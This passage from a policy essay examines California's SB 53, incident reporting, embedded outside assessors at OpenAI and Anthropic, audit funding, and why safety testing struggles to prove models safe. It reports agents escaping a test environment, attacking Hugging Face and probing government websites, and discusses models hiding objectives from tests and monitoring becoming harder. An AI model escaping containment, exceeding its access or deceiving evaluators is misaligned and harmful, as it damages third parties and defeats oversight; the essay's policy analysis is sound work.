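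Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models therefore has legal consequences. Its figure and the statute both include later training, so most of those models appear to fall below the statute's threshold. But 机器之心 describes the figure as the computing power for a single training run, while the statute adds the original run to any later work the developer does on the same model. If Anthropic built a new model by continuing to train an old one, the total under California law could be higher than its figure. The statute doesn't mention the computing power a large model uses to write training material for a smaller one, a common way to make small models more capable.

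A company that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above SB 53's compute threshold remains a frontier developer, even if it trains other models efficiently enough to stay below it. But the law requires release reports and incident reports only for models above the threshold, and the company's safety framework need only cover those models. A developer could therefore release a model below the threshold that is slightly weaker than its best, with most of the same dangerous capabilities, and not have to report on it under the law. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but a law should cover companies that wouldn't do so voluntarily.

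Opponents of SB 1047, the broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, had warned that a fixed threshold could cover routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones with worrying capabilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a definition covers a given company or model. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

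Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of setting a technical trigger for each model. This would solve the Anthropic problem, since Anthropic is clearly a large AI developer, but it would do less about a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. SB 53 already has a revenue test, so the easiest fix would be to apply the large developers' duties to their most capable models, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them, though someone would have to decide which models those are.

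OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed basing voluntary limits on a different measure, pretraining loss. It shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A law based on loss alone would miss any danger that arose during that stage.

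### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes.

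None of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold. The public found out about the attack because OpenAI decided to disclose it.

The same problem arose in September with government systems. On 25 September OpenAI announced that an internal review had found its agents interacting with US government websites in "unexpected ways". Ruskin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites* that the sites included two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and one with Census Bureau data. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed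 Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that agents also tried to break into a Department of Education website.

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to file an incident report about any of this. There were no reports of death or injury, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. Without such harm, the event might have counted as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring and the event had also demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that finds an unguarded route to the internet hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply either, since it covers only critical safety incidents.

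Other duties may well have applied. OpenAI must follow its own framework, which has to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. If the company assessed the catastrophic risk from these agents, and if testing counts as internal use, its next submission to the Office of Emergency Services had to include a summary of that assessment. Outsiders can't check, because they have no right to see those submissions or any incident reports. In September the public had OpenAI's own account, released when OpenAI chose. The Office's first yearly report on incidents is due in 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

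In August, OpenAI asked for a tougher version of SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin reports that it wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Because of the word "could", this definition would probably cover the failed attempt on the Education Department's website, but it would not cover access to data that anyone can download.

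OpenAI's definition would be an improvement, because SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or enormous damage. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses so that they can prevent crashes. A broader definition would bring in more trivial reports for the Office to sort through, but the extra work seems minor when the alternative is to learn about an escape from a company's blog.

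The state eventually got more information by other means. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing the state's investigations. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted to state officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also complained that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

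The suit's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Those older laws let the state ask a court to order a company to change what it does, while the only remedy SB 53 lists for a developer's failure to report or to follow its own framework is a fine. The court has not yet ruled on Bonta's allegations, but if the figure of 80 is right, a legal investigation uncovered it within a few months, after a year of routine disclosure had failed to.

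### What outsiders have done with the documents

The best baseline for judging SB 53 is the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published shortly before the law took effect. The index scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data sources, the computing power it used and how it monitors use of the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

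The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies, so the fall overstates how much any one developer's practices worsened. Companies also earn points for openness about many things that have little to do with catastrophe. Even so, an average of 40 is a poor result for an industry that had spent several years promising transparency, and it supports the case for a legal duty to disclose. The average can't show whether SB 53 has worked, because the law doesn't require disclosure of training data or computing power, two of the areas where the researchers found companies most secretive. A developer could therefore comply fully and still score badly.

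A better test of disclosure is whether anyone can use a published framework to hold a company to its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself at that risk level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

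The group's next complaint was stronger because it did not depend on interpreting an ambiguous sentence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet SB 53. In it, the company promised to assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers.

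OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI therefore published no rating for that risk, which its agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face.

This is the clearest success of disclosure so far, but it also shows the limits of disclosure. A small nonprofit compared two public documents and found that a promised assessment was missing. Without the law, there might have been no framework to compare, and OpenAI could have dropped the promise without explanation. But the complaint didn't delay any of the releases. Only the Attorney General can turn it into a case, and the suit Bonta filed two months later relied on other laws.

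Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Their study is mainly a guide to carrying out the law and does not try to measure whether the law has made models safer. One writer has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the study, but they show how few people both understand the subject and have no ties to the organizations involved.

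### Objections to disclosure

Developers worry that disclosure will give away trade secrets. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets from published documents if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The company must also keep the full version for five years so that the Attorney General can demand it later. This addresses the worry about competitors well, but nobody routinely checks whether a redaction is justified, so a company can also use redactions to hide embarrassing results.

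Disclosure can also help attackers, so SB 53 allows redactions for security and sends the most sensitive material to the state in confidence. Attackers might then target the state's files, which is a reason to limit access to them and to avoid collecting technical detail that officials don't need. Disclosing basic facts is much less risky, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that agents escaped from a test on a particular day, or that a company skipped an assessment it had promised.

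In the United States, companies can also argue that a disclosure law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, courts have generally allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial issues.

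A legal challenge would probably focus on disclosure of how much catastrophic risk a company considers acceptable, which is closer to an opinion than test results and incident dates, which look like facts about a product. SB 53's leniency helps it here, because the company chooses its own standard and only has to describe it truthfully. A law that dictated what a developer must say about extinction would be much easier to attack.

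A stronger complaint is that developers' disclosures produce paperwork without changing anything. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This gives a company's lawyers an incentive to replace precise promises with vague ones, because nobody can prove that the company broke a vague promise. The statute slows this by making the company publish and justify material changes, but it doesn't forbid them.

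AEI replies that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The first claim is persuasive, but the second depends on enforcement, and California's record in the law's first year gives it little support. OpenAI is reportedly rewriting its safety rules, but the reason is the Hugging Face attack, which it did not have to report. Outside audits might catch vague promises and missing assessments sooner.

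A $1 million fine is less than 20 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year, so a cynical executive could treat it as a small fee for keeping a bad result private. Defenders of the law can answer that the fine applies to each violation and that a published framework can also serve as evidence in other lawsuits, where more is at stake. Bonta's suit, for example, accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. Companies also care about their reputations with customers, investors and staff.

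These pressures work best on companies that already have a reputation for safety to lose. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $900 million, which is large enough to matter financially. New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations would be a little under an hour's revenue.

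## Who can check what developers say?

The Midas Project worked only from public documents, so it could not have told whether the assessments OpenAI did publish were correct. Checking that requires access to the models and the company's records. Independent assessors are outside bodies that test models or check a developer's safety claims. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both let assessors work inside their companies, on terms the companies largely set themselves.

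### How an outside check works

An assessment starts with a scope, the question that the assessor and the developer agree to examine. The scope matters because a team that agrees to test whether a model can help with biological weapons will probably not discover that the company's agents can escape.

For a long time, most assessors had access only to the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Assessors may also need unreleased versions, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, training records, and conversations with staff who know where the problems are.

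The assessor then runs tests, reviews documents, or does both. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams test how well the model could hack, plan laboratory work and deceive. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In May 2026 METR judged that part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

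Before publication, the developer reads the findings and can usually ask the assessor to remove confidential information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but a company could also use it to keep findings private until after a launch. Once the report is out, the developer can revise its documents, change its safeguards or do nothing, and a voluntary assessor cannot stop a release.

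### Following the rules and being safe

"Independent audit" can mean a check that a company followed its own safety framework or a check that its model is safe. For a compliance check, the auditor compares the company's promises with its records. If the framework requires a test before internal use, the auditor looks for a record of the test, its date and who approved the result. An ordinary audit firm could learn to do this, provided the promises are precise enough to tell whether the company kept them. Judging safety is harder because the assessor has to decide how dangerous the model is using tests that have serious weaknesses.

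A company with a weak framework can follow it fully and still release a dangerous model. A company can also fail to follow its framework when its models pose little risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If Anthropic did miss that threshold, its warning system is worth fixing while the risk is still low.

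### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

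METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study and interviewed about fifteen staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

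METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the internal use of AI agents at four companies, says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart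 from exceptions it noted.

Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. This is a better reason than most, because publishing methods for faster AI research would spread the acceleration that worries people. But the secrecy also affected what the public understood. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

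Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has only the public version.

About nine of METR's eleven weeks came before Anthropic's October announcement. METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's report is therefore a poor test of what six people with employee-like access can find.

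Anthropic has a very different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which will attack its newest models in tests and check their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has other business with Anthropic to protect. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither was available yet.

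### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, give them rather less access than that.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
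| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

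Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

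OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information from what it publishes because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more damaging, because outsiders know least about those models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is still inside the organisation.

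Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides the workspace. METR says it is funded by donations. Goodfire is harder to classify, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily inviting credible assessors but insists that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Both points seem right. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies in the White House accord have also promised to hire external auditors by 31 December.

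### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

A law could let developers choose their own assessors, require them to use government-licensed assessors, or have the government do the testing itself.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessor | The developer | The developer, or the assessor's donors | Quick to start | The developer can choose a friendly assessor or end the arrangement |
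| Licensed assessor | The developer, from an approved list, or the regulator | Developers, directly or through a common fund | A careless assessor can lose its licence | The regulator must be able to judge the assessors' work |
| Government tester | The state | Taxpayers | No client to please, and possibly a legal right of access | Depends on budgets, recruitment and politics |

Credit ratings provide unusually clear evidence on whether payment affects judgement. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. The researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase came in bonds that promised larger fees or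 were of lower quality, where the incentive to inflate ratings was strongest.

The evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in the year before it collapsed, which became the standard example of a compromised audit. But Mark DeFond and colleagues studied financially distressed companies and found no sign that auditors with large consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that the risk of lawsuits and a ruined reputation kept auditors honest. Inspection also seems to help. After Enron, the United States set up a board to inspect auditors, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors the board could inspect issued more warnings about failing clients, and reported more weaknesses in those clients'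 controls, than foreign auditors it could not.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose some plants for a new system, in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that another team would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

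These studies suggest that having clients pay their assessors does most harm when clients can switch assessors and nobody repeats the work. Voluntary AI assessment has both problems. Paying assessors from a common fund and having a regulator assign them would address the first. Rechecking would be harder to copy from Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and the second team would need the same access as the first.

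An assessor that refuses fees can still depend on the company it assesses. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to the company socially, and it has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. This doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, and METR has contradicted Anthropic in public at least twice this year, but Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer.

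Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove these supervisors, but they can still become too friendly with it. David Beim of Columbia University reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's bank supervision in 2009 and found a culture of deference to the banks. One interviewee reported seeing it take hold within three weeks of starting the job.

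Licensed assessors paid from a common fund look like the best of the three designs for compliance audits, because the work is fairly routine and the evidence on how assessors are paid applies most directly to it. Government testers are better placed to examine weapons risks, because the relevant knowledge may be classified.

### The audit duty that California dropped

SB 53 nearly required outside audits. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed that large developers undergo a yearly third-party audit of whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Even this stronger version of the bill would not have required anyone to certify that a model was safe.

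Lawmakers removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in early September 2025, shortly before the final votes. They don't appear to have given a public reason, but they most likely wanted to win over the industry and secure the governor's signature by giving up a requirement that was more than four years from taking effect. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which also included third-party audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, and technology companies had previously called audits too burdensome. Anthropic endorsed the bill within days of the change. The shortage of auditors explains the late start date, but it is a weak reason for dropping the requirement altogether.

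The committee's version also contained two less noticed provisions on outside assessors, neither of which is in the final law. One would have required developers to publish how much time and access assessors got before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company put on what they could say. The other would have banned contracts that stopped assessors from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

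Illinois's law shows that a state can require a yearly audit. The argument that audits are too burdensome also looks weaker now that the largest developers are inviting assessors in.

### Staff, access, secrecy and lawsuits

Very few people can do this work. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI while also working with the British AISI and the EU's AI Office, and its study of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half people. If Illinois and then other states require audits of every large developer, the same few organisations will be in demand everywhere. California chose to wait until 2030, which now looks far too slow. Legislators could instead start compliance audits early, using ordinary audit firms with some technical help, and reserve the specialists for judging models. Public grants would help train more specialists. Cooling-off periods would make it harder for assessors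 to move straight into jobs at the companies they examine, but such rules also deter some of the few qualified recruits.

The most serious weakness is that assessors depend on companies for access, so an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. The main remedy is to give assessors a legal right to the models, records and staff they need, and to require a developer that dismisses an assessor to explain why to the regulator. In the meantime, assessors can publish the conditions they worked under. Transluce will do so using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Developers reasonably fear leaks, but assessors can reduce the risk. In February 2026 METR described how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

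A law could define what a company may redact and have a regulator or another neutral body settle disputes. The full report should also go in confidence to an official who can act on it. OpenAI's board committee partly fills this role, but it answers to OpenAI's own foundation. Publishing the redacted evidence after a year or so might also work, since AI trade secrets lose their value quickly, but that is a long time to wait for evidence of a present danger.

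Assessors also face legal risks. A developer could sue for breach of confidence if a report reveals too much, and victims could sue if a model that an assessor approved later causes harm. A small nonprofit might not survive either lawsuit. Researchers have proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. The contract ban in SB 53's July draft would have helped with reports to officials.

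Protection from victims' lawsuits should be narrower, because the threat of being sued seems to be part of what keeps financial auditors honest. Rating agencies long argued that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech, and Standard & Poor's didn't settle government claims until 2015, when it paid $1.375 billion, years after the 2008 financial crisis. A reasonable compromise would cap assessors' liability for honest mistakes, leave them fully liable for recklessness or fraud, and require them to carry insurance. The insurance may be expensive at first, since nobody has much experience of what an AI assessor's mistakes will cost.

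## Can safety standards be written for frontier AI?

Even if an independent assessor concludes that a model is dangerous, the developer can still release it unless the law sets a minimum level of safety. An ordinary inspector could enforce some versions of that minimum, but others depend on measurements that nobody can yet make reliably.

### Kinds of standard

A process rule specifies the steps a developer must take but not the result they must achieve. For example, a law could require every developer to test a new model for dangerous skills before its own staff use it, and to have a named executive approve the results. An auditor can check the records fairly easily, but a developer can complete every step and still end up with a dangerous model.

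A capability limit requires specific safeguards once a model can do a specific thing. Developers' own safety frameworks already work this way. OpenAI's has two levels, as Bengio and colleagues describe it. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the company must add safeguards. At "Critical", it could open up new routes, and the company must halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk and still released it in September. Presumably it judged its own safeguards good enough, but a law could require someone outside the company to confirm that judgment.

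Security rules protect a model's parameters (weights) from theft. Some of the most detailed are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces them. Developers must prepare for attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also keep a register of every device that holds the parameters, encrypt the parameters, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and confine models so that they can't copy themselves to outside systems. An inspector can verify most of this. But the Code lets developers decide whether to expect attacks by foreign governments, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some of the protections data centres would need, such as a secure hardware supply chain,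 would probably take years to put in place.

A law could also require human oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must be able to "correctly interpret" the output. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the Act doesn't specify how accurate the interpretation must be or how to check it. A rule for frontier developers would work better if it named the decisions a person must approve, such as giving an agent internet access during a test. Even then, one employee supervising hundreds of agents may approve almost every request.

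The most ambitious standard would limit how fast capabilities grow, as the proposed SAFE AI Act would. Such a limit needs a measure of capability that both the company and the regulator accept. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, so a company and a regulator could use the same data and disagree about whether the company had broken the law.

### The EU's Code of Practice, step by step

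The European Commission published the Code in July 2025. Companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, but more than two dozen had signed the Code by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

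Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing a new model that is very good at biology. The company first identifies the model's risks. The Code lists four that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as a person with no scientific training using the model to grow a dangerous virus.

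The company then analyses each risk. It starts with evidence such as past incidents and expert interviews, and then tests the model. Its testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help from the model as the attackers in the scenario, and they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It normally requires outside evaluators too, but a company that searches early and finds nobody qualified can go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a set of probabilities or a word such as "moderate".

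The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it has already defined. In this example, a first-tier model might explain textbook biology, while a second-tier model could guide a novice through laboratory work that would otherwise fail. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose how much risk to accept, but that setting the criteria in advance stops them from changing that level just before a launch.

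If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This duty covers development and internal use as well as release. It goes well beyond SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't require that framework to prohibit anything. Before release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning.

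The Code is also stricter than California about reporting incidents. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if no one has died or been injured.

Its main weakness is that developers set their own tiers. A cautious company and a reckless one could both follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The AI Office could partly fix this by setting minimum tiers for the four named risks, while letting companies set stricter ones.

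### Why it is hard to prove that a model is safe

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a model does something dangerous less than once in a million tasks. Testers can use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a model completes n independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would probably have seen at least one failure.

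| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

A single failure raises the last figure to about 4.7 million. A developer with enough computers could run three million one-hour tasks, 10,000 at a time, in less than two weeks. But a person who spent five minutes checking each result would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use other AI models as graders, which also make mistakes. A failure rate of one in a million is also not very strict for a popular product, because a service that handled a billion tasks a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

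The calculation applies only to situations like those tested. A thousand rewordings of one question don't amount to a thousand independent tests. Attackers also look for unusual inputs that work. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. And if a model can tell that it is being tested, three million clean results are weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

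In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu developed this last problem into a general argument. Behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does, can show that it has a dangerous ability, because one success is enough. They can also support fairly narrow claims about bias or reliability. But regulators increasingly want to know that a model has no hidden objectives and isn't deceiving anyone. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

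The logic is hard to fault, but the accompanying survey is less solid. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, policies and other governance documents and concluded that many assume evidence that outside assessors can't get, but they checked only four of the documents against the original legal text. Their argument is also about proof, and regulators often act on less. A regulator that can't rule out deception can still require a company to limit what its agents can access.

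They also suggest looking inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test that searches a model's internal activity for signs of a particular behaviour, such as lying. In one experiment they cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that error rate, three million honest answers would still produce 30,000 false alarms. Independent assessors rarely have the access needed to run probes, and some of the other methods the pair propose don't yet work securely on the largest models. They therefore want a voluntary pilot, and say governments should demand narrower claims from developers if it fails.

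AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that audits before release and investigations after an incident could also become harder.

Even a sound test may apply to a system that no longer exists, because a company can change a hosted model's parameters, instructions or filters without changing its name. Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of the configuration codes that OpenAI attached to six models' answers. None of the six, including versions with a fixed date in their names, was stable enough to tie a test result to one system. Many of the changes may have been harmless maintenance, but an outsider can't tell. A testing standard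 therefore has to specify which version the result covers and which changes require a new test.

Fixed benchmarks also become outdated quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize. A rule proposed in March to require a licence for any model scoring above 50% might have seemed years from mattering, but it would have applied by November. If the threshold had been between 70.3% and 100%, lawyers could have argued over which setup counted.

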